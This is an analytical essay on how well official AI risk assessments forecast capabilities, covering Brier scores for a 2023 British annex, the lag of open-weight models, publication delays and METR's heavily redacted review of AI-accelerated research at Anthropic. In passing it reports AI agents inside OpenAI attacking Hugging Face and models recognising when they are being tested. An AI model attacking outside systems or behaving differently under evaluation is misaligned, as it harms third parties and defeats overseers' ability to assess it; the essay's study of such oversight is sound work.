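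Gladstone also stood to gain from the plan, which recommended spending heavily on educating officials about AI, because it sold AI briefings to officials. Beall had left the company by the time the plan came out, and that day he launched a political fundraising group that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, though Congress passed no such law that year. Gladstone later published a policy guide for Congress, based partly on the plan. These interests are a reason to want more than the company's own account of what people told it, though they don't make its forecasts wrong.

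### Asking insiders

Gladstone interviewed people who knew what the companies were building, a source the interim *International AI Safety Report* did not use. The interviews produced a list of specific dangers that might appear within one to three years. These warnings were closer to the truth than the interim report's wording on biological risk or the little that American intelligence agencies said about AI-assisted hacking.

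Insiders can also be wrong, and some have reasons to exaggerate. The survey quotes a leaked Anthropic document in which the company expected whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to get "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction would have appealed to investors, but it looks doubtful because several companies still compete for the lead.

The method was also more likely to produce striking claims of every kind. Someone who makes many bold forecasts will be early on some and right on others, and readers tend to remember whichever ones suit their argument. A probability scale and reviewers restrained the formal assessments, while Gladstone published neither a scale nor a count of who had said what. It could have asked all of its 200-plus contacts the same few questions and published the distribution of their answers without naming anyone.

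## Calculating a score for one report

Annex B, the British paper of October 2023 on generative AI to 2025, is the easiest of the official documents to score because it uses the probability yardstick throughout. Five of its judgements have an average Brier score of about 0.04, or about 0.12 if one disputed verdict is reversed. Both scores are better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, but five judgements, most of them easy, are not enough to show that the analysts had any particular skill.

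### The calculation

The table uses the midpoint of each official range.

| Judgement, for the period to 2025 | Official term | Midpoint | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in generative AI slows | Unlikely | 30% | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| Developers release larger and better language models | Almost certain | 97.5% | Happened | 0.0006 |
| Open models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 15% | Did not happen | 0.0225 |
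| Supply chains still impede sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists using AI | Almost certain | 97.5% | Held, as far as is known | 0.0006 |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 30% | Disputed | 0.09 or 0.49 |

If AI did not fully automate hacking in time, the average is

(0.09 + 0.0006 + 0.0225 + 0.0006 + 0.09) / 5 ≈ 0.04

and if it did, the average is

(0.09 + 0.0006 + 0.0225 + 0.0006 + 0.49) / 5 ≈ 0.12

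The first result has better support, since no model is known to have completed a full attack on a test network before 2026. A checker with a looser definition of "fully" could still count the espionage campaign of September 2025. Changing that one verdict would add 0.40 to the total. With five claims, this would triple the average score, from 0.04 to 0.12. With fifty claims, it would raise the average by only 0.008.

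Reversing the verdict on supply chains would worsen the average even more, from 0.04 to 0.23, because the analysts were almost sure of that claim. The evidence for the claim is mostly that nobody has publicly reported an attack in which AI removed the need for materials and equipment, so the qualification "as far as is known" matters.

The next table shows the best and worst averages the analysts could get if each probability were at one end of its range.

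| Probabilities used | Hacking not automated | Hacking automated |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable ends | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Midpoints | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Least favourable ends | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The two columns don't overlap. For this set of claims, deciding what happened matters more than deciding exactly what "unlikely" meant.

### Whether progress slowed

Checking the first claim requires a measure of how fast AI capabilities improved. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In the October 2025 version, GPT-4 scored 122 as of June 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models a year later, scored 130. OpenAI's o1 reached 141 in December 2024. Scores rose by about 8 points in the first year and 11 in the following six months.

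Someone scoring the claim in the summer of 2024 might well have concluded that progress was slowing. The reasoning models came out just early enough to settle that question even for the strictest deadline, 1 January 2025. The exact rates deserve little weight, because a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. However, tests of hacking and software work also showed rapid gains from late 2024.

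The second claim is easier to score. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly twice as much computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Llama also scored 6 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it was both larger and better, months before the deadline. Size soon became a poor guide to ability. By Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates, training GPT-5 took about an eighth as much computing power as training xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 scored at least as well. The analysts' statement that it was "unclear" how far larger models would lead to better practical applications was sensible but can't be scored.

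### Open models at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's index was DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored about 146, compared with about 154 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but other tests support the same verdict.

Some of those tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, and 56% of a set of software engineering problems, compared with 63% for GPT-5. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. A checker could have concluded that open models had overtaken the leading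 commercial ones only by relying on that test alone, and GPT-5 was already three months old.

The result is the same for the earlier deadlines. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 trailed o1 by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-R1 came closest in February 2025, when it matched the best American model on the measure in the Stanford report. It did not overtake that model, and OpenAI released o3 before the late April deadline. The analysts' 15% was therefore on the right side of 50%, and the event came close enough to happening that "highly unlikely" doesn't look overcautious.

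### How large the gap is now

Nobody seriously disputes that closed models still lead, but estimates of the lead range from about three months to eight or more. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI treats each model like a student sitting an exam, and estimates the model's ability and the difficulty of each task together:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

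Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old.

On public mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, also finds a larger gap on private tests, at 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models may work harder at improving their scores on public tests. If so, estimates of the gap that depend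 on public tests are too small.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in the result. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI committed to its tests before seeing how DeepSeek V4 Pro performed, which limits the room for bias. Mozilla has the opposite interest because it campaigns for open models, but its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) still puts them about 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete.

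The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI uses a lenient rule, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of resampled results. If the open model must score higher, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a public closed model reached the open model's score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime.

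Two other estimates concern models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level in overall ability with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The hacking estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Measured by | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
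| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

A correct forecast about who leads is little help in judging danger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first did so. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a later experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users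 had received the fixes. The analysts had raised this concern in 2023, in the same paragraph as their forecast, but gave it no probability.

### The claims left out

The five judgements above are a minority of the about eighteen distinct judgements in Annex B that use a yardstick term. The main omissions follow, along with two claims that lack a yardstick term.

| Claim | Official term | Reason for leaving it out |
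|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | None; "could" | No probability, and no threshold for "large" |
| Criminals are less likely to succeed in creating novel malware | None | No number, and no definition of "novel" |
| Unanticipated risks emerge | Almost certain | Hardly anything could prove it false |
| The race to build the best models intensifies | Almost certain | No measure of intensity |
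| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them | Almost certain | Requires knowing what they could have done without AI |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | Criminals don't answer surveys about it |
| Governments lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely | "Full" makes it nearly impossible to fail |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters more physical systems | Likely | No measure of risk |
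| Generative AI speeds up fields such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility | Does not specify how many fields or how much faster |
| Open models improve | Almost certain | Checkable and true, but too easy |

The last two rows show how much the average depends on the choice of sixth claim. Adding the claim that open models would improve lowers the average from 0.04 to 0.03. Adding the claim about biotechnology and other fields instead, and counting it as true, raises the average to 0.08, because the analysts gave only a 45% chance to something that probably happened. A checker could defend either choice.

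If a checker treated "could" as 50%, the sentence on synthetic media would have a squared error of 0.25 whether or not synthetic media filled the internet, and the average would again rise to about 0.08. Leaving out vague sentences therefore gives the analysts a better score.

Suppose a lenient checker scored all eighteen judgements, marking the three unlikely events as not having happened and everything else as true. The average would be about 0.05, or 0.08 if the checker counted hacking as automated. The result would be more stable mostly because it included claims that were very unlikely to prove false.

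### Why five claims are too few

Coin tosses would put all five claims on the right side of 50% only about 3% of the time. But this result is weak evidence of skill, because it was easy to predict in October 2023 that companies would release larger models. Without the two "almost certain" claims, the average score rises from 0.04 to 0.07, or from 0.12 to 0.20 if hacking counts as automated. A score of 0.20 is not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by giving every claim a 50% chance.

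A harder comparison is with someone who assumed, with 90% confidence each time, that the trends and obstacles of 2023 would continue. That person would score 0.01 if hacking was not automated, better than the analysts' 0.04, and 0.17 if it was, worse than their 0.12. Whether the analysts did better than this crude rule therefore depends on the verdict on hacking, the only one in dispute.

Luck also affects the score. The analysts received 0.04, the best midpoint score possible with the probabilities they chose. If those probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, the analysts had about a 40% chance of receiving it. Well-calibrated forecasters could therefore easily get this score, but so could underconfident ones who should have said 10% instead of 30%.

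Telling those possibilities apart takes many more claims. Suppose a checker wants to know whether events that analysts call "unlikely" happen 30% of the time or 15%. Annex B has two claims at 30%, but a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would need about fifty independent ones to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a weak correlation between the claims would also greatly reduce the information they provide. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, fifty claims contain only as much information about the average as eight or nine independent ones, and adding more claims could never raise that total above ten. Adding forecasts from other years, about other subjects, would therefore help more than extracting more sentences from Annex B. Ideally, outside forecasters would also have answered the same questions at the time, so that a checker could see whether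 the officials knew anything that others did not.

A larger sample would also need at least two independent raters. When most of the events don't happen, raters can agree often by chance alone. For example, two raters who each marked 90% of claims "did not happen" at random would agree 82% of the time. The checker should therefore report how far agreement exceeds chance, send disputed claims to a third rater, and publish the average under both verdicts for any claim still in dispute.

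## Why official assessments trail the models

When officials misjudged what AI could do, they usually underestimated it. The best-supported explanations are that people keep using reports long after their evidence is out of date, and that forecasters expected progress to continue at its past rate, but it sped up. Secrecy at AI companies makes both problems worse. Drafting by consensus and the NCSC's assumption of no breakthrough explain less than one might expect.

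### The age of the evidence

Publication lag is the easiest cause to measure. The experts finished writing the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024, and it came out 55 days later, on 29 January 2025, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The table compares this lag with the lags for some other documents, using a range where only the month of the newest evidence is known.

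| Document | Newest evidence | Released | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Annex A | September 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 25–54 |
| US threat assessment, 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 49 |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 |
| US threat assessment, 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 7 |
| International AI Safety Report, first update | August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 45–75 |
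| METR, assessment of Anthropic | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 |

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment gives no date for its newest evidence, so outsiders cannot calculate its lag.

These lags are fairly short. Even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by only about 40% in 55 days. A lag of that length can still matter if a developer announces a major model during it, as OpenAI did with o3 before the first edition came out.

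The evidence that readers rely on is usually much older than the lag suggests. Suppose researchers take three months to write up a test, officials take two months to finish and release the report that cites it, and a minister reads the report four months later. The minister is then relying on evidence nine months old. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows in that time by a factor of

2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

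so the report describes models able to do tasks only about a sixth as long as current ones can. If current models can manage 27 hours, the minister is reading about models that could manage less than five.

In 2025, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report also went without an update until October, when its evidence was ten months old. Bengio and colleagues wrote that in January the best systems could complete software tasks of about 40 minutes half the time, and that by August this length had risen to over two hours. Anyone still using the January edition that autumn was therefore reading about models that could do tasks only about a third as long as the best systems could by August.

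Old evidence can't explain the whole lag. The American agencies released their 2025 threat assessment only a week after they stopped gathering evidence, yet they didn't mention AI in its passages on hacking, although they had done so the year before. Forecasters who know their evidence is old can also allow for its age.

### Waiting for published research

The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research, so it can include little about a danger until somebody has studied it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that evidence on AI's risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Studies of people are especially slow. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026, so an official who cites it today is relying on results from models well over a year old. Nobody can convert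 a model's time horizon into laboratory skill, so it is hard to say how much has changed since the trial.

Writers can shorten the delay by accepting less formal evidence. GO-Science cited many preprints in 2023. The January 2025 edition used OpenAI's own tests of o1 and strengthened its wording on biological weapons four months after OpenAI released the model. The interim report of May 2024, which took no input from companies, had nothing comparable. This difference is the best evidence that the demand for published research causes delay, although o1 was also much better than the models available in May.

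Waiting for published research doesn't seem to be the main reason official assessments trail the models. Intelligence agencies can use secret sources instead, yet their public assessments were not well ahead of other official reports. Although the NCSC draws on classified intelligence, its May 2025 judgement on automated attacks is now the most doubtful in its series. The classified versions may have been better, but outsiders can't check.

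### Drafting by consensus

When dozens of people have to accept a sentence, its writers tend to choose wording that few will object to. Outside specialists review early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The combined draft then goes to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. This process takes time and encourages caution. Bengio wrote the most forward-looking passage of the first edition, the note on o3, without needing anyone else's agreement.

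But the rules do not require unanimity. The writers take up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", and no government has a veto. The UK government, which paid for the report, says there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first edition. It would be expected to say so, but the experts printed a panel member's objection, which suggests that the claim is true.

The need for consensus seems to explain why the experts wrote that AI might advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" better than it explains why official forecasts came out too low. AISI doesn't need thirty countries to approve its estimates of doubling times, and they still proved too slow as forecasts. Gladstone, which also wrote alone and had a staff of four, anticipated dangerous capabilities better than most, but it was arguing for regulation and had reasons to be bold.

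### What governments cannot see

In Annex B, British officials judged it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress. In Annex A, the UK Government Office for Science wrote that people inside the companies might know more about the next generation of models, which everyone else would find difficult to monitor. Outsiders also lacked good tests, and experts disagreed about how to measure progress.

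GO-Science also warned that many of the experts who expected human-level AI in the near future had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' need for investment was "highly likely" to influence what they said. The warning was fair, but it gave officials grounds to discount the people who knew most. Officials who cannot see the next model have no good way to tell whether a company's claims about it reflect inside knowledge or a need to attract investors.

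Governments now see more of frontier models than they did. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 3 December 2026, told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities.

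Testing before deployment leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI. Elmore did not say whether AISI has tested Anthropic's next model when replying to a question that mentioned the company's decision to pause its release. A company that delays a release, perhaps for good safety reasons, may also delay the government test that would normally precede it.

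After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI.

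### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of the information gap concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models for the work.

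METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing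 the confidential information.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. An official who had only the public version would have received firmer reassurance than Anthropic's own analysis supported.

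The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this view 113 days after that date.

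In November, Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help rivals. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, because a confidential copy would help rivals only if somebody leaked it.

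Reports on frontier AI can avoid heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted in the text, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The study was about whether agents might act against their developers, and information about that is probably less revealing to a competitor than details of how a company does its research.

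Full access would still leave a lot of uncertainty. After eleven weeks with internal data, METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration had been 1.3 times or 3 times the historical rate. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and the estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence, which outsiders cannot judge for themselves, had several plausible interpretations.

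### Breakthroughs and steeper trends

The NCSC based its January 2024 forecasts on there being no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. An assumption like this lowers a forecast if readers forget about it. Suppose analysts see a 25% chance of automated attacks without a breakthrough and an 80% chance with one, and a 30% chance that the breakthrough happens. The overall probability is

0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 80% = 41.5%

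On the British scale, that is a "realistic possibility". Analysts who assume the breakthrough away will report 25%, or "unlikely".

There is little sign that this happened. The assumption appears to have held, and the NCSC's most doubtful judgement is in its May 2025 assessment, which did not rely on it. A more reasonable complaint is that the NCSC wrote that the assumption "should be kept under review" without saying when. Its next public assessment came more than 15 months later, about eight months after OpenAI released o1.

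Projecting past trends has caused larger errors. Forecasters fit a curve to several years of results, so the slower early years lower the estimated growth rate, and the error compounds over time. At a projected doubling time of seven months, task length would grow 3.3-fold in a year. If it actually doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold, and the forecast is too low by a factor of three. AISI underestimated the rate of progress in hacking in this way twice within about six months.

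Independent forecasters also doubted that there would be a sharp acceleration. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 18%, even assuming that tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Their doubts suggest that officials weren't unusually slow to expect faster progress. METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration at one company does not prove the forecasters wrong.

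Bengio gave some warning of this in the note on o3, writing that researchers needed to understand better how developers' use of AI might affect the speed of AI development. If AI is now causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, as METR guesses, a trend fitted to the years before AI could do much research is probably too slow. That is a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast, but not to assume that every trend will keep getting steeper. Forecasts can also overestimate AI, as when most experts expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did.

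Staffing and political pressure may also have mattered, but there is little public evidence for either. GO-Science thanked the experts who helped with Annex A "often with unreasonable deadlines", which suggests the work was rushed. No public evidence shows that British ministers asked officials to tone down a forecast.

### Whether the remedies work

The International AI Safety Report responded to the delay by publishing updates between editions. The table shows why this helps more than faster publication. It gives the age of the evidence just before the next issue appears, and how much task length will have grown by then if it doubles every 3.6 months.

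| Schedule | Age of evidence | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 55-day lag | 13.8 months | 14-fold |
| Yearly, one-week lag | 12.2 months | 11-fold |
| Every six months, 55-day lag | 7.8 months | 4.5-fold |
| Every three months, 55-day lag | 4.8 months | 2.5-fold |

The updates also leave gaps. The November 2025 update focused on safeguards, so only one update between the first two full editions covered capabilities. The February 2026 edition is now ten months old, and at the same doubling time, models can now do tasks about seven times as long as they could then. Updates also help only readers who find them, and someone who has saved the full edition may never see them.

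Testing before release can give officials a head start of days or weeks over the public. It can also mislead them if the company keeps improving the model. After testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, AISI received a newer version that did better. A minister who had seen only the first result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, testing before release has also become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Test reports should therefore name the exact version of the model, and officials should repeat the tests after large updates.

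Permanent testing teams seem to be the most useful remedy so far, because they can update their findings faster than an annual report can. Within about three months, AISI revised its estimated doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete from 8 months to 4.7, and it publicly reported when new models beat that trend too. But AISI has trouble making its tests hard enough. The longest task in its set of short hacking exercises would take an expert 12 hours, and the best models complete nearly all of the long ones. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test. At a 3.6-month doubling time, task length grows about 2.6-fold over five months, so testers have to design for models much more capable than those available when they start.

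Closer monitoring does not appear to require a large staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take roughly 440 person-weeks a year, or about ten full-time staff. Finding ten people with the right skills might be difficult, but persuading the companies to give them access and let them publish would probably be harder.

The record on revising old assessments is mixed. The interval between the NCSC's full assessments grew from about 15 months to about 18, while models were improving faster. But the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in December 2026 with a new public statement, only four weeks after its latest assessment. It usefully warned there that older analysis was probably out of date, though readers would have known sooner if the 2025 assessment had carried an expiry date.

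### Whether it is better to be late

Some delay may be worth having, because the caution that made the official reports late also protected them from overstating what AI could do. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* quotes the first edition's warning that early measures "might prove unnecessary". Governments that act on a false alarm waste money, may lock in rules that don't work, and may be ignored next time. In Hong and colleagues' trial, virologists' median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Officials who had published that forecast as a warning would have overstated the result almost eightfold.

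A report can avoid a false alarm without implying that little will change by giving a range, a probability and a review date. An official writing today could say that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and that there is an 80% chance that the figure will be between 50 and 110 hours by the end of May 2027. Those limits roughly match doubling times of about seven and three months. The official would also promise to review the forecast on 1 March, or sooner if a model passed 80 hours.

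An 80% range like this should still miss about one time in five, and journalists may report only the top of it. But readers would know how unsure the official was and when to stop relying on the number, and a checker could score the forecast. Having to state a probability also keeps the official from giving a range so wide that nothing could fall outside it.

A range also helps with spending decisions. If preparing for an attack costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%. An estimate of 15% to 40% justifies the spending, even though most of that range is "unlikely" or lower on the British scale. An estimate of 5% to 20% doesn't justify it, because the chance could be below 10%, so a minister might pay for the cheapest precautions now and decide on the rest at the review.
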